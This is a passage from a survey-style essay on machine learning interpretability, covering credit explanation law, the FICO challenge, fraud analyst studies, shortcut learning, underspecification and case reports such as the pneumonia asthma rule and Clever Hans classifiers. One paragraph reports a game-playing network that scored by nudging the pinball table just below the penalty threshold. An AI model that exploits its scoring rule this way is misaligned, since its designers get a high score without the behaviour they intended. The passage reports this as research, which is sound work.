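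The Court also suggested that it might be enough to give people a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the example of the card balance and the new job, the company could tell the applicant that a low balance alone would have been enough for approval, which is more useful than a list of two factors. It could find this out by running the model again with a different balance, without knowing how the model works. A right to such an explanation therefore doesn't rule out opaque models. The company also has some discretion, because many changes could reverse a refusal and it chooses which to mention.

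Neither kind of explanation shows that the decision was right. SmarterArticles reports that three German researchers argue, on mathematical grounds, that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. An accurate explanation of a bad model still helps someone who can recognise the fault, but a refused customer sees only their own case and has little to compare it with.

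Two newer EU laws add to this right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Providers must make these high-risk systems transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret the output. Those companies must appoint human overseers who can overrule the system. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

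The Act doesn't require a credit model to have a simple form. A lender could argue that a neural network with feature attributions is transparent enough, and a court would then have to decide how faithful the attributions must be.

### What financial firms report

Legal duties have not kept firms from using models they don't fully understand. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services – 2024*. Three quarters already used AI. Among respondents, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The main explanation was that many firms bought models from other companies. About a third of all uses came from third parties.

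These figures are evidence against the prediction that institutions will reject what they cannot understand, but they are weak evidence about credit decisions. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance, and the survey covered insurers and other businesses as well as lenders. A bank may accept a tool it doesn't understand for summarising documents and still insist on a scorecard for loans. Firms also judged their own understanding, and one that has examined its models closely may be more aware of what it doesn't know than one that has a chart of feature attributions.

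Feature importance scores and SHAP were the most popular explanation methods in the survey. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, warn that these methods can be inaccurate or unstable, giving different explanations for similar cases. They also argue that strict explainability requirements could prevent banks from using models that perform better. They suggest that supervisors could accept some loss of explainability if banks manage the risk in other ways, and could restrict complex models where the stakes are highest, such as calculating how much capital a bank must hold. Their proposal makes sense only if the complex models perform better than simpler ones.

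### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. It released anonymised records of about 10,000 applicants for lines of credit secured on their homes. The records contained 23 factors, such as the number of accounts in good standing and the share of available credit in use. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall seriously behind on payments within two years and explain their predictions.

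*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes an entry in a competition whose organisers expected teams to train a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University found that an interpretable model was about as accurate, so it didn't need a black box. The team grouped related factors into ten small models, each of which produced a risk score, and a final step combined the ten scores. A loan officer could see that an applicant did badly on, say, recent missed payments, and then look inside that small model to find out why.

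A team from IBM searched for the shortest useful set of rules. Its model predicted that a borrower would repay if they met all three conditions in either of two sets. Both sets used the number of satisfactory accounts, the share of revolving credit in use, and an outside estimate of the borrower's risk. The rules were slightly less accurate than the best models. IBM won the challenge, and the Duke team received a separate award from FICO.

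Models of all kinds get a little over 70% of cases right on these data, which suggests that the available factors limit accuracy more than the form of the model does. This supports Rudin's broader view that complex models often have no advantage on structured data. But a lender should be careful about applying the result to its own business. FICO had already turned raw credit records into 23 meaningful factors, and a complex model might find more in a borrower's full transaction history, where nobody has done that work. About half of the borrowers in the data were bad risks, far more than in a normal loan portfolio. Small differences in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

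The IBM rules are easy to follow, but one of their three inputs, the outside risk estimate, is opaque. It combines other risk markers into one number, and someone reading the rules cannot see how.

The challenge compared models but did not test whether loan officers made better decisions with the readable ones. Rudin suggests that opaque models persist partly because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could write the model down and use it themselves.

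### Fraud analysts and explanations

Some of the best evidence about decisions in finance comes from fraud analysts, who approve or decline suspicious purchases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) worked with Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, and gave a handful of its professional analysts real past transactions to review in three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then also the model's fraud score, and finally the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees).

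The analysts were most accurate but slowest with the transaction details alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A study that compared only the score with and without explanations would have shown that explanations helped, but not that the analysts were more accurate without either.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. One important change was to measure how much money the analysts' mistakes cost. Simple accuracy counts a missed $2,000 fraud and a wrongly declined $20 purchase as equal mistakes, although they are not equal to a shop. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, according to *Are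 model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023).

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether explanations add anything to a score, and the second deserves more weight because it measured the outcome the business wanted. Both had too few analysts to rule out a small benefit, but they make a large one unlikely for these methods and this task.

Chen and Talwalkar, who both contributed to the later study, describe a cheaper way to investigate the problem. Researchers train a second model to make the analyst's decision from the same information the analyst would see, with or without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help even this model, it probably contains little usable information about whether the purchase was fraudulent. Tests of this kind with Feedzai matched the disappointing results from the analysts. A person might use an explanation in ways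 the second model does not, so the test is better for discarding weak explanations than for proving that one works.

In a related experiment outside finance, Chen, Talwalkar and others asked people to match documents, as a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Popular explanation methods highlighted text that had influenced the model. Most participants found the highlights helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. A different tool improved decisions by highlighting passages the documents shared, without trying to explain the model. A fraud analyst might gain more from seeing a customer's usual purchases than from seeing why the model gave today's purchase a score of 0.8.

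### Loan officers who can adjust a model

Loan officers may have information that a lending model doesn't include, such as that a customer has just won a large contract. Rudin argues that opaque models make such knowledge hard to use, much as a doctor may not know whether a model has already accounted for a patient's kidney function.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use a machine-generated score to decide how much to lend. A randomly chosen group got a slider that let them move the score up or down. The study found that this discretion improved credit outcomes. The slider did not explain the score, so the result supports using people's knowledge more than it supports interpretability. It does not show whether the lenders would have adjusted the score better if they had understood it.

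Two other field experiments complicate the case for human judgment. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly introduced credit scores to the loan committees of a bank in Colombia. The committees became more productive, and their members worked harder even when they only expected to see a score later. Part of the benefit therefore came from expecting a score to compare their decisions with, rather than from the information in it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, randomly assigned car loan applications to human or automated decisions and found that the automated loans were more profitable. Human discretion may help when the lender has a continuing relationship with a business customer, but do harm when a stranger applies for a car loan and the officer knows little beyond what is on the form.

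Discretion also makes the legal duty harder to meet. Under the CFPB commentary, if a score falls in a grey area and an officer refuses the applicant after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The bank can rerun its model to check the reasons based on the score, but it has to rely on the officer's own account for the reasons based on the review.

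## Theory: why a test score can miss a flaw that a person would see

The argument from correction assumes that a model can do well on a held-out test set and still have a serious fault. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen, and when an expert's attempt to fix the fault would make things worse.

### A scanner tag and a true sign

Suppose hospital A wants a model that detects a disease on scans, and half of its patients have the disease. Staff send most of the sicker patients to one scanner, which prints a small tag in the corner of each image. As a result, the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, while a true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, matches it in 85%. At hospital B, the tag appears on a random half of the scans, so it doesn't help predict the disease, but the sign still matches the diagnosis in 85% of cases.

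The table compares three models that hospital A might end up with. One has memorised the diagnosis for each patient's identification number, so it can only guess for new patients.

| Model relies on | Accuracy in training | Correct on 1,000 held-out cases at A | Correct on 1,000 cases at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| Tag | 95% | 950 | 500 |
| Sign | 85% | 850 | 850 |

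The held-out test shows that the first model has overfitted. But the tag model scores higher than the sign model on this test, because the held-out scans come from the same hospital as the training scans and carry the same tags. At hospital B, the tag model does no better than chance.

Letting the model use both cues doesn't solve the problem. If the cues make their mistakes independently, they disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the tag is right in 77% of those. The most accurate model for hospital A therefore follows the tag whenever the two conflict, so it makes the same decisions as a model that uses only the tag.

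More test data from hospital A doesn't help either. With 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves the tag model's score by about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 cases, it moves the score by only about 0.07 points, so the hospital would just become more certain of the wrong choice.

### When an expert should remove a suspect cue

Someone who sees that the model relies on the tag can ask whether other hospitals tag their scans in the same way. Let p be the probability that they don't and the cue fails. In that case, removing the tag and relying on the sign raises accuracy at the new hospital from 50% to 85%, a gain of 35 points. If the cue holds, removing it lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, a cost of 10 points. On average, removal pays when

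35p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/45 ≈ 22%

More generally, if removing a cue gains g points when the cue fails and loses c points when it holds, removal helps on average when the probability p that the cue fails is greater than c/(c + g). An expert who removes cues like this one can be wrong about three out of four of them and still do more good than harm.

The test score at hospital A provides only one of these numbers, the 10-point loss. The 35-point gain requires data from hospital B or an assumption about how badly a failed cue performs. The probability of failure has to come from someone who knows how hospitals use their scanners, and the argument from correction depends on people adding this kind of knowledge.

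The 22% threshold applies when every future patient is at the new hospital. If half are still at hospital A, where the tag works, the chance of failure at the new hospital has to exceed 44%.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule that relies on a spurious cue, like the tag model's, a "shortcut". It sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same source. Fewer still, including the rule the designers intended, keep working when the data change in ways that shouldn't matter.

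To illustrate this, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location was unrelated to shape, because it had learned to classify by location. No test on pictures with the original layout could have shown which of the three it was using.

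Researchers only partly understand why networks learn some rules rather than others. According to Geirhos and colleagues, under the usual training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that predicts the answer. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same operations to every part of an image, so it could not have used location in this way.

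A person who learned that the network was using location would see the fault at once. Other shortcuts, such as fine image patterns almost invisible to the human eye, are much harder to recognise. Removing a shortcut can also be difficult. Geirhos and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Deleting applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The removal rule works only if the cue is gone, so an expert also has to look for substitutes.

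### Underspecification

In the hospital example, the tag model is the most accurate at hospital A, so any good training procedure will choose it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem, which they call underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many models may do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

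Forecasting an epidemic gives a simple example. In the standard model, the number of infections at first grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts cannot separate these two possibilities, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%.

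D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

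Underspecification makes correction easier because, when several models tie on the test, people can choose one that ignores a suspect cue without lowering the test score. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on when staff ordered blood tests, which depends on ward routines as well as patients' health. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out data. In the removal rule, c (the test performance lost by removing a cue) was therefore zero, so any chance that the timing cue would fail elsewhere was enough to justify removing it.

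However, a reader's findings apply only to the version of the model they examined. Retraining on the same data can produce a model that relies more on a different cue, so a hospital that retrains its model needs someone to check it again.

Using a simpler kind of model doesn't prevent underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different ones and still do about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants, and a model's accuracy on British participants barely predicted its accuracy on the others. People can read the weights in a linear model, but choosing between two such variants takes outside knowledge of genetics, and even a geneticist may not know which one matters.

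### Overfitting to a reused test set

A test score can also mislead when researchers have used the same test too often. If 1,000 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the luckiest will typically get about 55% right. Someone who reports only that model will seem to have one that predicts better than chance. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold when people choose each new model after seeing how the earlier ones scored.

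Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

Such a drop can come from overfitting to the old test, from a difference between the old and new pictures, or from chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for only about a point. The newest models tended to lose less than older ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because researchers had had more time to tune them to the old test. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet to about 1.1. The order of the models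 hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score equally, but they thought the new pictures were probably harder.

Small choices in collecting the pictures made a large difference. Recht and colleagues assembled three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool, and average accuracy differed by about 14 points depending on how many human labellers had matched each picture to its category. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the replication had matched new pictures to old ones. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so overfitting could account for even less of the drop.

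Results from Kaggle contests are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* puts the typical effect among top entries at less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a contest with only 90 cases in its public test set and another whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. The second is relevant to hospitals, because thousands of scans from a handful of patients are a much smaller test than they appear. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and final scores generally move together, with large gaps in some contests.

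One possible reason the effect is small is that researchers mostly ignore models that fail to beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test set. Another, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models are so similar that testing many of them gives fewer chances of a lucky high score than their number suggests.

Language models are a harder case because outsiders don't know what they were trained on, which may include questions similar to those on the test. Hardt recommends training every model on the same material for the task before comparing them, so that none benefits from better preparation.

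When a reused test set gives a misleading score, reading the model may not help, because a model that scored well by luck may contain nothing that looks wrong. A fresh test set is a more direct remedy. But the stable rankings don't show that spurious cues are harmless. Recht and colleagues deliberately drew their new pictures from the same sources as the old ones, so any cue that misled the models' developers before would probably have misled them again.

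### The set of nearly equally accurate models

The ties behind underspecification are also the basis of an argument for interpretable models. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f, among the types under consideration, whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

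error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

Rudin argues that the set of models that predict about equally well is often large, because limited data cannot separate them. If the set is also varied, it probably contains some models simple enough to read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the argument more formally. The argument gives a reason to expect an accurate interpretable model in many fields, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem.

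Rudin's main example is the reoffending model with more than 130 inputs, a commercial score called COMPAS that American courts use. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that standard machine learning methods do about as well as COMPAS on this problem, which suggests that COMPAS is not unusually poor and that matching it is meaningful.

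The procedure that found the list looks for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching for the best possible list is much harder than ordinary training and could take impractically long on some data, although it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

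### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On a fixed dataset, considering only interpretable models can never improve the best achievable fit, so a loss of accuracy is always possible. But Rudin finds that the loss is often negligible for tables of meaningful variables, as in the FICO challenge.

Rudin also objects to treating the data as fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results, corrected problems in the data and dropped false assumptions about how the records were produced. Readable models can therefore be more accurate if people use what they learn from them. But they take more expertise and computing time to build, and a team with a small budget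 might get better results by spending it on improving a complex model.

The argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were nearly tied, and nobody can read any of them. A large set of good models may contain no readable ones if every good solution must build its own features from pixels.

For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training examples. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. But they only partly meet Lipton's standards of transparency, because a viewer can see which parts the network matched but not how it calculated the resemblance. Seeing the matched parts may still be enough to catch some faults.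 A doctor who saw the network matching the corner of one scan to the corner of another would quickly find the tag.

Both sides of this dispute usually measure accuracy on held-out data from the training source. Replacing the tag with the sign lowers that accuracy by 10 points, even though it raises accuracy at hospital B by 35. An apparent loss of accuracy from interpretability may sometimes come from giving up a spurious cue.

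### Testing at other sites instead

Hospital A could have found the problem without reading the model, by testing it on scans from hospital B. A hundred scans with known diagnoses would be plenty, since the tag model would get about 50 right and the sign model about 85. Geirhos and colleagues want tests on systematically different data to become standard.

Some useful tests don't require a second hospital. D'Amour and colleagues describe comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the prediction changes. For the second test, developers here could paint over the tag.

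But someone first has to suspect the tag, and reading the model is one way to come to suspect it. The test also needs data from a hospital that uses its scanners differently. If hospital B used its scanners as A does, the tag model would pass the test there and then fail at hospital C. When D'Amour and colleagues put 100 versions of a language model through a range of such tests, the results on different tests were mostly only weakly related, so passing one test gives little assurance of passing another.

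Tests do have the advantage that nobody has to interpret the model correctly. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's workings should count as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current methods don't meet this standard. In one case they cite, researchers found a pattern of activity linked to a language model's refusals in chat conversations, but the finding did not hold for web text.

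Under the removal rule, a test helps most when the chance that the tag will fail is 22%, because keeping the tag and removing it then give the same expected accuracy of 85%. A test that established whether the tag will fail would raise this to about 93%, since the hospital could keep the tag only if it works. The further the expert's estimate is from 22%, the less the hospital gains from testing.

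### Experts who reject true patterns

Experts can also mistake a real pattern for a spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human performance, so a model that departs from how experts think isn't necessarily wrong.

The harm depends on how well the experts distinguish spurious cues from genuine ones. Suppose a model uses 20 cues, two of them spurious, and removing any of them has the same gains and losses as removing the tag. Two experts each catch 90% of the spurious cues, but one also rejects 10% of the genuine cues and the other rejects 40%.

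| Average result | Selective expert | Suspicious expert |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cues removed, out of 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Genuine cues removed, out of 18 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Share of removed cues that were spurious | 50% | 20% |

The selective expert is well above the 22% threshold. The suspicious expert catches as many spurious cues but falls just below the threshold, and so does more harm than good. An expert needs to be more selective when a model has fewer spurious cues.

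Rudin argues that an interpretable model may find the same hidden patterns as a black box if its form is flexible enough, so using one need not mean losing discoveries. Experts can then see a surprising pattern and investigate it. They can also delete it, which they could not easily do in a neural network.

Surprise alone is a poor reason to remove a cue. An expert who knows that hospital A sends its sickest patients to one scanner has a specific reason to expect the tag to fail elsewhere, but one who has never heard of a link between a blood protein and the disease has no such reason to distrust the protein. A cue unrelated to the cause of a disease is still worth keeping if it predicts equally well wherever people will use the model.

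## Case reports: flaws found by reading a model

Real models have had faults like the invented scanner tag, and people have found some of these faults by reading the models. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that compared several methods for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of dying. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients, a network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

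The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But the researchers wanted a model to help decide who needed a hospital bed. As Murdoch and colleagues point out, a hospital that used such a model without reading it would have given patients with asthma lower priority for admission.

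The researchers inferred that the neural network must also have learned that asthma lowered the risk, but nobody found this pattern inside the network. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could change the asthma weight by hand.

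The readable rules were therefore useful even though nobody planned to use them on patients, because they revealed a problem in the data that affected every model. Because of this problem, the researchers abandoned the most accurate model instead of correcting it.

### An additive model with pairwise terms

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M, which has the form

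g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is the baseline. Each fᵢ is drawn as a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ as a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. A grid can show, for example, that cancer adds the most risk in the youngest patients.

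The training procedure first fits the single curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. This model kept ten pairs, so a reader has 56 graphs to inspect.

Each graph averages zero across the training patients. A value above zero raises a patient's risk and a value below zero lowers it. If the baseline risk is 10%, or about −2.2 in log odds, the graphs work as follows for a patient who is average in every other respect:

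| Patient | Contribution to log odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| Average | 0 | 10.0% |
| Aged 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 or more | 23.2% or more |

An expert can edit the model by deleting a graph or redrawing part of it. Every graph averages zero, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. Other researchers have since built tools that let doctors make these edits on screen.

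On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, the readable models did slightly better than the complex ones.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |
| Additive model with single curves only | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so chance may explain some of these differences. The comparison omits the old neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients. That would put them roughly level with the new model, and a 2017 abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the two as equally accurate. Caruana and colleagues did not report a test on the other dataset from the 1990s, where the network had beaten logistic regression by 0.09.

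### The other odd patterns

The new model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the graphs revealed several other surprises.

| Pattern in the model | Explanation that Caruana and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease lowers risk | Earlier or more aggressive care, as with asthma |
| A history of chest pain lowers risk | Earlier or more aggressive care, as with asthma |
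| Having no result for a blood urea test lowers risk | Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy |
| Risk doesn't vary for heart rates from 40 to 120 | The data contain no rates in this range, apparently because staff coded normal rates as zero |
| Risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement, with changes in activity and health insurance |
| Risk jumps at age 86 | Doctors treat the very old differently, or the jump is an accident of training |
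| Risk falls above age 100 | Mild overfitting, since there are very few such patients |

Caruana and colleagues had not confirmed most of these explanations, and they wanted further investigation before anyone removed the terms for lung disease and chest pain. The original project had missed both patterns, even though its researchers had readable models and were worried about this kind of fault.

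*GAM Changer* (2021), which describes one of the editing tools, found that two complex models trained on the same patients had the same age pattern as its additive model, though the pattern was harder to see in them. This supports the inference from the 1990s that a pattern in a readable model is probably also present in an unreadable one.

A reader can see a pattern without knowing what caused it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal because each graph, like the vaccination weight in Lipton's example, depends on which other inputs the model has. *GAM Changer* shows how a user could smooth the curve between ages 81 and 87 to match doctors' expectation that risk rises gradually. If doctors do treat patients over 85 less intensively, that edit would make the predictions less accurate and hide evidence of a problem in their care.

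Models also get harder to read as they grow. In a second project, Caruana and colleagues trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They could not go through all the terms, so for each of three patients, they showed the six that added most to the risk. This can help a doctor understand a high score, but it would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma term lowers risk and would have been near the bottom of the list.

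### Why deleting the asthma term may be the wrong repair

The simplest repair is to delete the asthma graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) does this and calls it a conservative edit, because the model then treats asthma as neutral, although asthma arguably should raise the predicted risk. The invented figures below show how much that can matter.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
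|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 die (5%) | 25 of 100 die (25%) | 70 of 1,000 die (7%) |
| No asthma | 40 of 1,000 die (4%) | 1,080 of 9,000 die (12%) | 1,120 of 10,000 die (11.2%) |

Patients with asthma do worse than others under either kind of care, but better overall because most of them get intensive care. A model trained without data on the type of care learns only from the last column. Deleting the asthma term gives these patients roughly the average risk of 10.8%, less than half the 25% they would face with ordinary care. An expert could redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the last column doesn't show how far to raise it.

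Weld and Bansal describe another repair, adding the treatment as an input and retraining the model. They expect the model to then learn that asthma by itself increases risk, because it can compare patients who received the same care. In the invented data, a pairwise term for asthma and treatment would help, because asthma adds much more risk under ordinary care than in intensive care.

This repair has its own difficulties. A new patient hasn't been treated yet, so staff would have to ask for the predicted risk under ordinary care. For patients with asthma, that prediction would be based on the 100 who received ordinary care, and if doctors had sent every one of them to intensive care, there would be no data for that prediction. Doctors also tend to give the most care to the sickest patients, so intensive care may look harmful unless the data record how sick patients were.

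Testing the original model at another hospital would probably not have revealed the problem. If doctors there also sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the model would have predicted those patients' risk of death accurately. Its predictions become dangerous only when a hospital acts on them and changes who gets care. The pneumonia case is therefore stronger evidence for reading models than most of the image cases, where outside data could have exposed the fault.

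### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two programs that recognise objects in photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture and combines the summaries in a weighted sum. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The network was much better overall, but on horses the two scored almost the same, 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

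The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model's calculation and divides the model's output among the pixels. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they added the tag to the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output.

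Here a person found the flaw by reading an explanation, and an experiment confirmed it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a heat map can expose such a fault from a single picture, whereas the PASCAL contest's organizers and entrants had overlooked the tags for years. Testing on horse photographs from another source would probably have lowered the score without showing why.

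The long delay shows only that nobody had run the right test, though Lapuschkin and colleagues take it as clear evidence that studying a model's outputs does not work. Covering the corners of the pictures would have exposed the problem, and they concede that a very attentive person might have spotted the tags just by looking through the photographs.

The tag also cannot account for most of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse pictures did not have it. To find out what else the classifier used, the researchers used a program to group similar heat maps. Two groups centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. A third centred on the horse and rider, and a fourth on hurdles and other features of riding events.

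The same procedure revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers then changed the padding and found that it strongly affected the network's output.

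Their third example was a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers then watched the games, they saw that the network scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose, because the nudging earns a high score in the video game but would soon end the game on a real table.

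Researchers call models like the horse classifier "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. The investigators discovered this by changing what Hans could see, much as someone might test a model by covering part of a picture.

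### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

Images from hospitals not used in training revealed a flaw in a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the model on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new images from all three sources.

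| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored 0.931 largely by telling the hospitals apart. Mount Sinai labelled 34.2% of its images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The drop at Indiana showed that something was wrong, although its exact size is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

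Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but different gaps between the two hospitals' rates. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. As the gap widened, the network's score rose on new images from the two hospitals and tended to fall at Indiana.

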